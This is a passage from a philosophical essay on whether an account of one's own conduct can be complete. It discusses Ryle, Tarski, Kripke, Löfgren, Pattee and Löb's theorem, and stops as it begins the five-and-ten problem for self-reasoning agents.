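The argument assumes that a record of a machine's state always becomes false when the machine stores it. Suppose forty of a machine's hundred memory cells are full, and it uses an empty cell to record how many are full. Writing "40" makes the record wrong, because forty-one cells are now full, but writing "41" makes it correct. The number 41 is a fixed point, since it takes the effect of recording it into account. Some facts have no fixed point. If a lamp turns off when the machine records that it is on, and turns on when the machine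 records that it is off, the record is always wrong. Popper's conclusion therefore holds for some machines and some facts about them, while Breuer's theorem supports a weaker general limit, that no method of self-measurement works in every state.

Prediction also probably does not require up-to-date information. If a machine is deterministic, a complete description of its state at nine o'clock fixes its state at noon, including every change it makes by storing and using the description. A designer could supply this description in advance, as von Neumann did for his automaton. At ten o'clock the description is an hour out of date, but it still implies what will happen at noon. The obstacle is that the machine may be unable to finish the calculation in time.

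Popper's second argument was based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, one of which shows that a consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper considered a machine that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about the information it will then have. But a designer could make the machine print "error" in response to every such question. Its output would then be easy to predict, even though the mathematical question remained unanswered. A limit on what the machine can prove therefore need not limit predictions of what it will print.

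Takács argues that self-prediction is impossible by imagining a person, Peter, whose brain works as mechanically as a computer. The laws L and the state S of his brain imply a prediction P, which Peter reads on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so his state is now S′, which implies a new prediction P′, and so on. Takács concludes that Peter can never calculate his own decision in advance.

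The argument establishes only that reading P changes Peter's brain, and his decision may stay the same. If P is that he will have soup for lunch, and he likes soup, he reads it and has soup. Besides, if S includes the monitor and everything else that will affect Peter, then L and S already imply that he will read P and what he will do afterwards. Takács replies in a note that the result of a calculation can still count as new information when it appears, which is true but doesn't make the result false.

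Popper also argued that once a system obtains information about its predictor, the two form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. This can be easy. For example, a computer forecasts when its printer will run out of paper and prints the forecast on the same printer. If 201 sheets are left, other jobs use 50 an hour, and the forecast uses one, the computer subtracts one sheet and correctly forecasts that the paper will last four hours.

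### Wolpert's inference devices and self-simulation

Popper's argument depends on how machines store information, and the arguments from step counts depend on how long calculations take. The physicist David Wolpert gave an argument that depends on neither in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He considers all the possible histories of a universe. An inference device has a setup, which determines what question it addresses, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both are features of each history. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees that the conclusion is yes when the quantity has that value and no otherwise.

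No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is my conclusion no?" Its conclusion would then have to be yes exactly when it was no, which is impossible.

Two devices, A and B, cannot both infer each other's conclusions either, provided that any setup of A can occur together with any setup of B. If A can infer B's conclusion, some setup of A guarantees that the two conclusions match. If B can infer A's conclusion, some setup of B guarantees that they are opposite. If both setups occurred together, the conclusions would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

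These proofs use no laws of nature, so they hold in deterministic and indeterministic universes, and for observation and memory as well as prediction. They depend on a strict definition of inference, under which a device must be right in every history that contains the relevant setup, not just nearly all of them. The result about a single device covers only the conclusion it is currently giving, so it does not rule out a device correctly predicting today what it will conclude tomorrow. The proof that A and B cannot infer each other applies only if their setups can vary independently.

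Wolpert's later work seems to reach the opposite result. In *Implications of Computer Science Theory for the Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he assumes that a program can compute how the universe develops and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. The second assumption requires unlimited memory. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that such a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself.

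The two results are compatible because a system can simulate itself without being able to answer correctly a question when giving any answer makes that answer false. The recursion theorem also doesn't limit how long the simulation takes. If the computer imitates the universe step by step, it needs a shortcut to forecast its own conduct before that conduct occurs.

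## Does an account of one's own conduct stand above that conduct?

Ryle's argument for the hierarchical view depends on what it is to comment on something, not on how fast a system calculates or how much information it can store. In chapter VI of *The Concept of Mind*, he defines a higher-order action as one whose description has to mention another action. Applauding is an example, because describing it requires mentioning the performance. Advertising is of a higher order than selling, and blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting. The blackmail is higher only in the sense that a description of it has to mention the desertion, while the desertion can be described without mentioning the blackmail.

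Children first direct such actions at other people, by mimicking them, giving them orders or catching them in lies, and later learn to do the same to themselves. Ryle infers that self-commentary is the same kind of activity as commentary on anyone else, and just as open to bias and carelessness. His argument about its limits, in section 7 of the chapter, has four steps:

1. To describe or judge one's own conduct is to perform a further act, of a higher order than the conduct it concerns.
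2. A higher-order act cannot be the act on which it is performed.
3. A comment on one's own conduct therefore leaves out one act, which is the making of that comment.
4. Another comment can cover the omitted act, but it leaves itself out in turn.

Self-commentary only ever reaches the last act but one, which Ryle calls "eternal penultimacy". He illustrates it with a singing-master who criticises a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings. The master then tries to parody every word he sings himself, including the parodies. He sings the first word of a song, parodies it, parodies the parody, and never reaches the second word. Singing faster does not help, although every word he utters is eventually parodied. Similarly, one critic can review a book, another can review that review, and a third can review the second review. An editor could publish a review of any review, but at no stage would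 every review have been reviewed.

### The elusive "I"

Ryle uses the argument to explain why people feel that they could in principle describe yesterday's self completely, but never today's. In his view, "I" indicates the person who says it, just as "now" indicates the moment at which someone says it. It is not a name, though the feeling may lead people to conclude that it names something hidden behind their ordinary characteristics. A self-description leaves out the act of giving it, but that is an ordinary act, which the speaker can describe a moment later and other people can describe too.

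Ryle holds that every comment leaves out some act, but his claim allows that another comment may cover that act. He also denies that there is a highest level of comment, because any act of commenting or criticising is itself open to criticism. A higher-order account therefore has no special authority over the conduct it describes.

Ryle applies the same reasoning to self-prediction. Predicting one's own act is a higher-order act, and he argues that a person cannot take it into account in making that prediction. But a person's state of mind just before acting may affect what they do, so they overlook at least one relevant fact. Similarly, an adviser can give someone the fullest possible advice but cannot at the same time advise them how to take it. Ryle concludes that a person who tries very carefully to anticipate their next act or thought is likely to be wrong. He adds that other people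 may still be able to predict it, and that the person may still be able to explain it afterwards.

Predicting one's own act may affect it, but that does not make the prediction likely to change the act. A prediction can also take its own making into account. The conclusion that careful self-predictions are likely to be wrong is therefore too strong. Suppose a woman has just enough time to catch a bus. Instead of leaving, she writes "Writing this note will make me miss the bus", and it does. She has considered the effect of making her prediction, the one fact that Ryle thought she must overlook. She needed to foresee only that writing would take too long, not every movement of her pen.

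### Accounts that cover themselves

Her note is also a counterexample to the second step of Ryle's argument, because it is about its own writing. Such accounts are common. "This sentence has five words" is true, and so is "I am speaking English" when said in English. A diarist can write "I have written every entry in this diary, including this one, in ink", which describes how that entry itself was written. A self-printing program goes further and outputs a complete description of its own text.

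Kripke (1975) argues in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that a sentence can refer to itself without circularity, because it can be named before it has a meaning. His example is "Jack is short", where "Jack" is a name for that sentence. He first treats the sentence as a string of marks and names the string "Jack". Once the name is in place, the sentence is meaningful and true. Ladstaetter uses the same method to construct a sentence stating that the sentence itself does not appear in yellow.

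Ryle's examples make the second step look more general than it is. A parody needs an original to exaggerate, and a missile needs a target somewhere else, but a description has no such requirement. Ryle accepts that a higher-order action can concern an act that has not happened yet, as when someone bribes a voter before an election. If so, it is hard to see why a description could not concern the act the speaker is still performing.

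A defender of Ryle could reply that the diarist's sentence still leaves out the pressure of the pen and the reason for writing. It does, but this shows only that a commentary on one's own conduct must omit some details, which is equally true of comments on other people. *The Concept of Mind* makes the stronger claim that such a commentary cannot describe its own performance at all.

### Tarski's theorem

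A more serious limit is that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences, as the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. Such a language can describe its own sentences and the result of filling in a blank in them. It also contains the word "not", and each of its sentences is either true or false. The language of basic arithmetic is rich enough, because Kurt Gödel showed how to number sentences so that operations on them become calculations.

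Suppose such a language has a predicate "true" that applies to all of its true sentences and to nothing else. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. Let F be the text "Filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation gives a sentence that is not true".
2. Fill the blank in F with a quotation of F, and call the resulting sentence λ.
3. λ describes the sentence that results from filling the blank in F with F's own quotation, and states that this sentence is not true. But that sentence is λ. So λ is true if and only if it is not true.

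The language therefore has no such predicate. Like the self-printing instruction, λ uses one text twice. Gödel's technique uses the same method to produce, for any chosen property, a sentence that ascribes that property to itself. The contradiction arises only when the property is untruth.

A richer language can define truth for the original one. Suppose the original language, L₀, contains sentences such as "Snow is white". A metalanguage, L₁, adds the predicate "true₁", which applies to the true sentences of L₀, so L₁ contains "'Snow is white' is true₁". But L₁ cannot define truth for its own sentences. That requires a third language, L₂, with the predicate "true₂", and so on without end. Kripke stresses that Tarski proved a theorem and did not prohibit self-reference. L₀ can still describe its own sentences and even define truth for restricted classes of them.

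Tarski's ladder of languages resembles Ryle's series of comments, because each level covers the one below and there is no top. But Ryle's commentator omits only a single act, which the next sentence in the same language can describe, while in Tarski's theorem a language lacks a whole concept, which no further sentences in that language can supply. Tarski's result therefore gives the hierarchical view a more secure basis for one purpose, judging the truth of every sentence in a language, but it does not prove that no comment can be about itself.

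### Levels that depend on the facts

Ordinary speakers use one word, "true", without numbering it. Kripke describes a case in which no numbering works, so a defender of Tarski's ladder cannot always say that the context supplies the number. In this case, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each man means to include the other's assertion. If every assertion has a fixed level and can cover only lower levels, they cannot both succeed.

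Yet the facts may settle who is right. If at least one other thing Dean has said about Watergate is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's assertion is true. Kripke concludes that a statement's level should depend on what people have actually said, and that the speaker does not have to choose it in advance.

His theory starts with sentences that do not mention truth, such as "Snow is white". It then assigns truth values to sentences about the truth of those sentences, then to sentences about the truth of these, and continues until another round would settle nothing new. The result is called a fixed point. Sentences that get a truth value this way are grounded. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, because checking it only leads back to the same sentence. The sentence λ is also ungrounded, and in this theory it is neither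 true nor false. The language can then contain its own truth predicate, but some of its sentences have no truth value.

Whether a self-account is grounded can depend on what else its author has written. Suppose a diary has ten entries, and an eleventh reads "Most of the entries in this diary are false". If six of the ten are false, the eleventh is true. If only four are false, the eleventh is false. If exactly five are false, the eleventh is paradoxical. If it were true, only five of the eleven entries would be false, which is not most of them. If it were false, six of the eleven would be false, which is most of them, so it would be true. The eleventh entry is worded the same way in all three cases, so the diarist could write the paradoxical one without noticing anything wrong.

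Ryle reached a similar idea in a 1951 article on the word "heterological". An adjective is heterological if it does not describe itself, so "long", a short word, is heterological. If "heterological" is heterological, it describes itself and so is not heterological. If it isn't, it does not describe itself and so is heterological. Slater's *Namely-Riders* quotes Ryle's answer. The word supposedly lacks the property it stands for, namely that of lacking the property it stands for, namely that of lacking the property, and so on. Since the series never arrives at a property, Ryle thinks there is nothing to decide. Gomułka's *Zagadnienie heterologiczności w pracach Nathaniela Lawrence'a i Gilberta Ryle'a* (2009) points out that this solution does without a hierarchy of languages, which Ryle's school at Oxford considered artificial. Ryle's own hierarchy therefore covers acts but not languages.

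Kripke's theory still requires a metalanguage for some claims. Since λ has no truth value, it is not true. But "λ is not true" makes the same claim as λ, so it has no truth value within the language either. One can truly state that λ is not true only in a metalanguage.

Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, avoids this by assigning truth values to tokens, which are particular occurrences of a sentence on paper or in speech. Suppose someone writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1. That sentence is not true, and they write the same words on line 2 to say so. The token on line 2 is true, because it is about the token on line 1 and not about itself. On this view, as in Ryle's series of comments, a later statement can express what an earlier one could not, even in the same words.

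### A tower of interpreters

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language with a built-in hierarchy of accounts. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, another copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end.

Suppose the user's program has set x to 5 and is about to print x + 1. The program can call a reflective procedure, which runs at level 1. The procedure receives the expression the interpreter is working on, a record of the variables and their values, and a representation of the steps that remain. It can print a report that x is 5. It can also change x to 7 in the record, and the program then resumes and prints 8. A 3-Lisp program can therefore use the account of its own conduct to change that conduct.

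The reflective procedure has its own variables, which are not in the record it receives. A second reflective procedure could examine them from level 2, but its own variables would belong to level 3. Each report on the program's present state therefore omits the state of the procedure that produces it, much as Ryle's comments leave themselves out. Every level runs the same interpreter, however, so a single text describes the structure of them all, including the level at which a procedure reads that text.

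No computer could run infinitely many interpreters. But above a certain level, each one would only run the interpreter below it in the standard way, so the computer can omit those levels without changing the result. It adds a level only when a program needs one. Similarly, in Ryle's hierarchy a further comment is always possible but never required.

### Awareness without commentary

Someone who hears a musical note normally seems to be aware of hearing it, even if she doesn't comment on it. If this awareness is a further mental act, Ryle's series of higher-order acts would seem to apply to experience as well as commentary.

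The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a listener's awareness of hearing a note is a further act. On his higher-order theory, her hearing is conscious because she also has a thought that she is hearing the note. This does not start an endless series of thoughts, because the second thought is usually not conscious. It becomes conscious only if she has another thought about it, as she may when she deliberately examines her experience.

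Franz Brentano took the opposite view in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He held that hearing a note is a single act with two objects, the note and, secondarily, the hearing itself. He believed that all mental acts are conscious, so if the listener's awareness of her hearing were a separate act, it would need another act to make it conscious, and hearing one note would require infinitely many acts. Rosenthal avoids this regress by accepting unconscious thoughts, so Brentano's argument alone cannot settle the dispute.

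Uriah Kriegel defends a modern version of Brentano's view in *Subjective Consciousness* (2009). One argument for this view is that if awareness of an experience were a separate thought, it could occur without the experience. The listener might think she was hearing a note when she was hearing nothing. Rosenthal accepts that it would then seem to her just as if she were hearing one. His critics find it odd that a conscious experience could consist of a thought about a state that does not exist. If the awareness is part of the experience, it cannot occur without the experience.

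Kriegel has to explain how a mental state can represent itself. On many theories, a state represents something partly because that thing causes it, and nothing causes itself. He suggests that one part of the state represents another part and so represents the whole, as a picture of the front of a house is also a picture of the house. This may work, but it brings his view closer to Rosenthal's, because one part of the state is now about another.

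Ryle's own account of intelligent action suggests a third possibility. Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, reads him as holding that an action consists of bodily behaviour performed in a certain manner, and that the manner is not a second event alongside the behaviour. A clown who trips cleverly does not also perform a separate act of cleverness, and someone may sing attentively without also observing herself sing. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle says that a mimic has to know that she is mimicking and use her knowledge of the other person's gestures, but does not have to describe those gestures to herself. For Ryle, then, knowing what one is doing need not be a comment on it, and so need not begin a series of comments.

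Even if Brentano is right, an experience that includes awareness of itself may not include a complete account of itself. A listener can be aware that she is hearing a chord without being able to tell how many notes she hears. She can find out by attending to it or asking a musician. Ryle was wrong to think that every account must leave itself out, but part of his argument survives, because a later act, or another person's, can cover what an account leaves out.

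## Does an account of one's own conduct run alongside it?

Ryle's singing-master could have sung the first word of his song without parodying it, but some conduct is harder to separate from a description. A cook who follows a recipe depends on the recipe, and the recipe has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. On the complementary view, a description and the process that carries it out depend on each other in the same way.

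### Complementarity in physics

Niels Bohr introduced the term "complementarity" into quantum mechanics in a 1927 lecture. In classical physics, an observer can measure a system without appreciably disturbing it, but every quantum observation involves an interaction that the observer cannot neglect. Physicists can define a system's state only if they isolate it, and can observe it only if they let an instrument interact with it, so they have to trade definition against observation. *Complementarity in language* (Löfgren, 1992) treats this trade-off as Bohr's primary notion of complementarity and distinguishes it from a later one, which concerns pairs of experiments. For example, a bubble chamber shows an electron's track, as if the electron were a particle, while an interference experiment shows a wave-like pattern. The two descriptions are complementary because an account of electrons needs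 both, but no arrangement fully reveals both.

### Löfgren's linguistic complementarity

Lars Löfgren, a Swedish systems theorist, applied the idea to language. He uses the word "language" broadly, for DNA and programming languages as well as English. Each has descriptions, such as genes, programs or sentences, and a process that interprets them. Interpretation leads from a gene to a trait, from a program to a computation and from a sentence to its meaning. Löfgren gives four formulations of what he calls the linguistic complementarity:

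1. Nobody can completely describe a language's interpretation process in that language.
2. Within a language, describability and interpretability pull against each other, so more of one means less of the other.
3. Self-reference within a language is always partial, though it comes in degrees.
4. Nobody can detach themselves from language, because describing a language requires one.

Löfgren (1996), in *Shadows of language in physics and cybernetics*, calls these views equivalent, but the second claims more than the first. Nobody can memorise an entire encyclopedia, but that does not mean memorising more of it makes anything else worse.

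Löfgren's main argument in *Towards system* (1988) starts from the premise that a description people can communicate with must be finite and stay the same while someone reads it, even if what it describes is endless or changing. "Count upwards from 1 without stopping" has six words, and a reader who understands it must already know how to get from each number to the next. Löfgren infers that interpretation always uses some properties of the interpreter that the description leaves out, so no language can completely describe its own interpretation.

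This conclusion is hasty, because even if one sentence does not explain how readers understand it, another sentence in the same language can. The second sentence also needs a reader, whose abilities a third can describe, and the series begins to resemble Ryle's. The argument does establish that every description depends on a process that the description does not supply.

Logic provides an example of this dependence. Suppose a notebook contains the sentences "If it is raining, the street is wet" and "It is raining". A reader who concludes that the street is wet has taken a step that is not written there. Adding "From these two sentences, conclude that the street is wet" only gives the reader a third sentence to apply, and the same is true of any further instruction. Lewis Carroll built a dialogue on this regress in 1895, and Löfgren cites Bertrand Russell's related point that a system of logic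 needs rules of inference as well as axioms.

### How much of itself a program can describe

The third formulation, about degrees, is easiest to see in programs. Löfgren divides the route from a program to its behaviour into three steps. A code number stands for a list of instructions, the list specifies a machine, and the machine produces the behaviour when it runs. By Kleene's theorem, some program prints its own code number. A better one decodes the number and prints its own list of instructions. Von Neumann's automaton goes further and builds the machine. But no printout or construction can replace the last step, running the machine. For that, Löfgren says, the designer has to rely on a reality that "automatically" turns the structure into behaviour.

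But a complete description of a thing need not do what the thing does. In a general-purpose programming language, a programmer can write an interpreter for that same language, which specifies exactly how each instruction leads to the next step. 3-Lisp depends on this. Löfgren notes that a program can check whether a given sequence of steps is what a given machine does with a given input. The first formulation is therefore false of the interpreter's structure, but it is true of the interpreter's behaviour in one important respect, because no program in the language can decide, for every program, whether the interpreter will finish running it.

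### The trade-off between describability and interpretability

Löfgren illustrates the second formulation with the choice between an ordinary programming language and one that admits all and only the programs that always finish. An ordinary language has well-defined descriptions, because a mechanical check for errors such as missing brackets and misspelled commands can identify its legal programs. But some legal programs never finish, so the interpretation process does not always yield a result.

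The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture shows a drawback of the restricted language. An ordinary language allows this program, although nobody knows whether the search will end. The restricted language allows it only if the conjecture is false, so checking whether it is legal would require settling the conjecture. A mechanical check that worked for every program text would solve the halting problem.

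In Löfgren's terms, a designer who chooses the restricted language increases interpretability and loses describability. But a language that fixes in advance how many times each loop repeats keeps both the mechanical check and the guarantee that programs finish, although its programs cannot compute some functions.

| Language | Mechanical check for legal programs | Every program finishes | Computes everything that always-finishing programs can |
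|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming language | yes | no | yes |
| All and only the programs that always finish | no | yes | yes |
| Repetitions fixed before each loop begins | yes | yes | no |

No language has all three advantages, because the diagonal argument would then produce a program that always finishes but differs from every legal one. A designer can have any two, so they have to choose between describability and interpretability only if they want to keep every function.

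An example from set theory fits the first formulation better. Suppose that speakers of a language who can describe a set can also describe the set of its members that meet some condition. Let U be the set of all sets that have a description in this language, and suppose U has one too. Then the set z of all members of U that are not members of themselves also has a description, so z belongs to U. But then z is a member of itself if and only if it is not, which is a contradiction. Speakers of the language therefore cannot use it to describe U, the full range of sets that its descriptions stand for, although someone with a richer language can.

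Löfgren also changes what he means by interpretability. In his 1992 paper, a designer increases it by admitting new sentences, provided the interpretation process succeeds for some of them. In the 1998 paper, the designer does so by removing programs that never finish. Removing programs admits nothing new, so by the earlier standard the restricted language is no more interpretable than the ordinary one. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen complained in *From Complementarity to Bootstrapping of Distinctions* that Löfgren's concept lacked formal clarity and concrete illustrations. The programming language is a good illustration, but the complaint about clarity seems right.

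### Symbols and dynamics in living cells

The physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee developed a version of the complementary view for living cells. A gene's sequence of chemical letters is the same whether the cell reads it quickly or slowly, but the growth and chemistry that the gene controls take place at definite speeds. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee (2001) calls the division between these rate-independent symbols and rate-dependent dynamics an "epistemic cut". He holds that an account of the cell needs separate descriptions of the symbols and the dynamics.

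What a genetic symbol stands for depends on the molecules that read it. In most genes the letters TGA mean "stop here", but in human mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, they stand for the amino acid tryptophan. The letters are chemically the same in both places, but the molecules that read them differ. These molecules include enzymes that attach each amino acid to a carrier, which matches particular groups of three letters. The cell's own genes specify these enzymes, so the cell needs the enzymes to read its genes and the genes to make the enzymes, a condition Pattee calls semantic closure.

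A cell therefore contains a description of much of the machinery that interprets its descriptions. Only something that already has the machinery can use that description. A chemist who had the letters but not the code could not look up the code in the genes for the enzymes, because reading those genes requires the code. The genes also specify the order of a protein's amino acids but do not describe the physical laws that make the protein fold. Löfgren likewise says that genetic interpretation ultimately relies on behaviour in the environment that the genes do not describe.

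A further problem is how such a circle could begin. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) offer a formal model in which semantic closure evolves in stages, from simple reaction networks to chemical systems that construct themselves and anticipate events. This kind of model can show that a gradual route is coherent, but it cannot show that life took that route.

Rocha (2001) argues in *Evolution with Material Symbol Systems* that the division into symbols and dynamics is also useful to organisms. He compares agents that reproduce from a stored genetic description with agents that reproduce by inspecting themselves. He concludes that open-ended evolution needs both symbols and a material process of self-organisation through which the bodies they specify develop.

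Pattee's two descriptions can be used together, unlike Bohr's mutually exclusive experiments. A biologist can sequence a gene, measure how quickly the cell makes the corresponding protein, and use both results in one explanation. A sufficiently detailed physical simulation might follow every atom in the cell without treating any molecule as a symbol. It would predict the same protein, though its output would not show that two differently folded molecules carried the same gene. *The necessity of biosemiotics* (Pattee, 2007) describes the distinction between matter and symbol as epistemic, meaning that it concerns how people know and describe things, not two kinds of substance. On that reading, his claim is plausible, but it concerns explanation and does not limit what a physical description can predict.

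### Autonomy and control

The computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the biologist Francisco Varela applied complementarity to the boundaries of systems. A biologist can describe a cell in terms of control, by recording how it responds to nutrients and other outside influences. She can also describe it as autonomous, a network of reactions that maintains the membrane holding the network together. In *Systems and Distinctions; Duality and Complementarity* (1991, first published in 1979), Goguen and Varela stress that divisions between systems and their environments are ones "which we make ourselves", and that different people find different divisions convenient.

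*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) draws a similar contrast for self-reference. One approach explains it by the organism's representation of itself, and another by circular causation, in which the organism's operations maintain and modify the organisation that produces them. The paper treats each approach as incomplete and suggests that together they may give a fuller picture. This is sensible advice about method, but it is much weaker than Löfgren's thesis, because it may still be possible to combine two incomplete accounts in one language.

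### Does the hierarchy return?

Someone who says that a restricted programming language has gained interpretability and lost describability has to compare it with the original from outside, which Löfgren acknowledges takes a metalanguage. His statement of the trade-off thus puts the programming language on one level and his description of it on another, as the hierarchical view would.

Löfgren answers that some languages have no metalanguage. He calls a complementarity transcendable when a metalanguage can completely describe the object language, and nontranscendable when no such metalanguage can exist. He thinks people can infer from simpler languages that a natural language such as English cannot completely describe itself either, but he denies that they can conclude from this that English has a metalanguage or ever will.

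This answer is coherent, but it leaves his case for English weak. The proofs about programming languages and set theory work because logicians can define those languages precisely and reason about them from outside. For English he has only an extrapolation from those proofs and the argument about finite sentences, and that argument does not show that any particular fact about interpretation is impossible to describe. So the complementary and hierarchical views disagree on a question that neither Tarski's theorem nor the halting theorem settles.

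Heylighen argues the opposite, that a metalanguage is always possible. If two aspects of something turn out to be inseparable, he says, people should suspect the way they have drawn the distinction. According to relativity, two people moving at different speeds can disagree about whether a sufficiently distant event has happened yet. Physicists found rules for converting one person's description into the other's, rather than declaring past and future complementary. They also found that both people agree on whether a signal travelling no faster than light could connect two events. The example is a good reason not to give up too early, but it does not prove that every case has such a solution. Heylighen proposed a "structural language" that he expected to become its own metalanguage, but he conceded that its success remained to be proven.

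### A new result or a reading of Tarski's?

Tarski's theorem has definite conditions and a proof, whereas Löfgren calls the linguistic complementarity a "thesis" and a "hypothesis" and cites the theorems of Gödel and Tarski as support for it. Its proven instances were already theorems or follow from the same diagonal argument. Löfgren generalises them to every language, including those of genes and ordinary speech.

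The generalisation needs care even among formal languages. In 1950 the logician John Myhill published a formal system that can define truth for its own sentences. Tarski's contradiction does not arise in it, because the system has no word for "not". Löfgren could fairly reply that the system still cannot express that a sentence is untrue, so it does not describe its own interpretation completely. But this means that what a language leaves out varies from one language to another, and it cannot be determined from the thesis alone. Someone has to prove a theorem about the particular language. The thesis is not a stronger result than Tarski's, but it is a useful reading of his, because it draws attention to the process of interpretation, which is easy to forget when looking at a list of true sentences.

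### Do all complementarities reduce to the linguistic one?

Löfgren claims that every other known form of complementarity reduces to his. In his 1992 paper, he argues this in detail only for Bohr and the philosopher Henri Bergson, who had used the term in 1907. If a supposed complementarity does not fit, he treats it as the ordinary idea of two sets that together make up a whole, which he says does not need the concept. This makes a counterexample hard to find, because anything that fails to reduce to his form no longer counts as complementarity.

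To reduce Bohr's complementarity to the linguistic kind, Löfgren treats definition as a kind of description and measurement as a kind of interpretation, since physicists measure an electron to find out whether a sentence about it is true. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not yield Bohr's conclusion. Bohr's argument depends on the quantum postulate, a discovery about nature. In a world that obeyed classical physics, people would still use finite sentences to describe changing things, so linguistic complementarity would hold there without Bohr's. Löfgren replies that quantum mechanics, unlike classical mechanics, includes measurement in its subject matter and so has to describe its own interpretation. But physicists can also describe a thermometer in classical terms, and this does not create a quantum limit.

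The resemblance to Bergson is closer. Bergson held that science describes time as a series of moments and cannot capture its flow, which people know by intuition. Löfgren had independently argued that no formal theory can completely describe time. He adapts Gödel's method to construct a true sentence stating that no time goes with any proof of that sentence, and infers that a theory of time cannot prove it. The sentence concerns time only because proving things takes time. It shows a gap in what a theory can prove, and this gap is not obviously the flow that Bergson thought science missed.

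### Where the two views disagree

The two views are compatible wherever a language has a metalanguage. Both then allow a complete description from a higher level, and the complementary view adds only that the lower level still needs a process to carry out its descriptions. We don't have to choose between them for a whole organism either. Pattee and Kull agree in *Between physics and semiotics* that biologists need complementary descriptions both for matter and symbols and for the different levels at which these are organised.

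The hierarchical and complementary views disagree about whether an account can cover itself. Ryle denied that a comment could be about its own making. Löfgren allows partial self-reference, and his example, "this sentence contains precisely fortyfive letters", is true, so the complementary view is right on this point. The hierarchical view also holds that there is a further level above the last available language, while Löfgren allows that there may be none. Nobody has shown which is correct for English.

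Their other disagreement is about dependence. On Ryle's account, the conduct can happen without the comment, and the comment is the later or higher act. This fits a person who describes her walk to work, since she would have walked the same way in silence, but not the cook, whose actions depend on the recipe, or a cell, whose genes and enzymes depend on each other. The same sentence can describe conduct or influence it. A woman who tells a friend "I leave at six" may be describing a habit she would follow anyway, or she may leave at six because she has said so.

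## Can a reasoner trust its own account of itself?

A woman who tells a friend "I leave at six" can support the claim by adding that she is usually right about her plans. A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove might want to support its conclusions in a similar way, by proving that whatever it proves is true. Two theorems of logic show that it can't prove this, even if it has a correct description of itself and has never made a mistake.

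A reasoner that works in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can treat its own proofs as objects of arithmetic, because Gödel's numbering turns each proof into a number. For any sentence φ, the arithmetical sentence □φ states that some number encodes a proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, a claim made from outside the system that a proof of φ exists. The general claim "whatever I prove is true" then becomes a collection of sentences of the form □φ → φ, one for each φ.

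### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let ⊥ be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ states that PA never proves this falsehood, which amounts to stating that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this:

PA ⊬ ¬□⊥.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result. For any sentence φ,

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

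The reasoner can therefore prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer. If the reasoner adopted this principle, written □φ → φ, for every φ, it could prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, a contradiction.

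Löb's proof begins by supposing that PA proves □φ → φ:

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference produces a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "If ψ has a proof, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, PA can also prove that it has one. Together these give a proof of φ. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By the initial supposition, PA proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ. It can verify that it has done so, which gives □ψ, and from step 3 it follows that φ.

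Everything the reasoner proves may still be true. A proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence of that anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The reasoner lacks only the general premise that whatever it proves is true, which it might need when reasoning about itself. A stronger system can include "whatever PA proves is true" as an axiom, but it cannot prove the same about itself. Repeating this step produces a ladder of systems like Tarski's ladder of languages.

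The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. One of them, a logic of belief, assumes that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, is right about what it does and does not believe, and never believes a contradiction. The paper offers weaker logics that avoid the problem, and concludes that the standard ones are unsuitable for modelling agents that reason about themselves. The standard logics remain suitable for many other purposes, such as modelling what card players believe about each other's hands.

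Löb's theorem can also help a reasoner. Levine's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. PA proves that two FairBots would both cooperate if there were a proof that they do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore also proves that they cooperate, so they do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for programs that search only for proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, though Levine lists the required size of k as an open problem.

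### The five-and-ten problem

The FairBots benefit from a proof that makes its own conclusion true. In the five-and-ten problem, such a proof costs an agent money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible.

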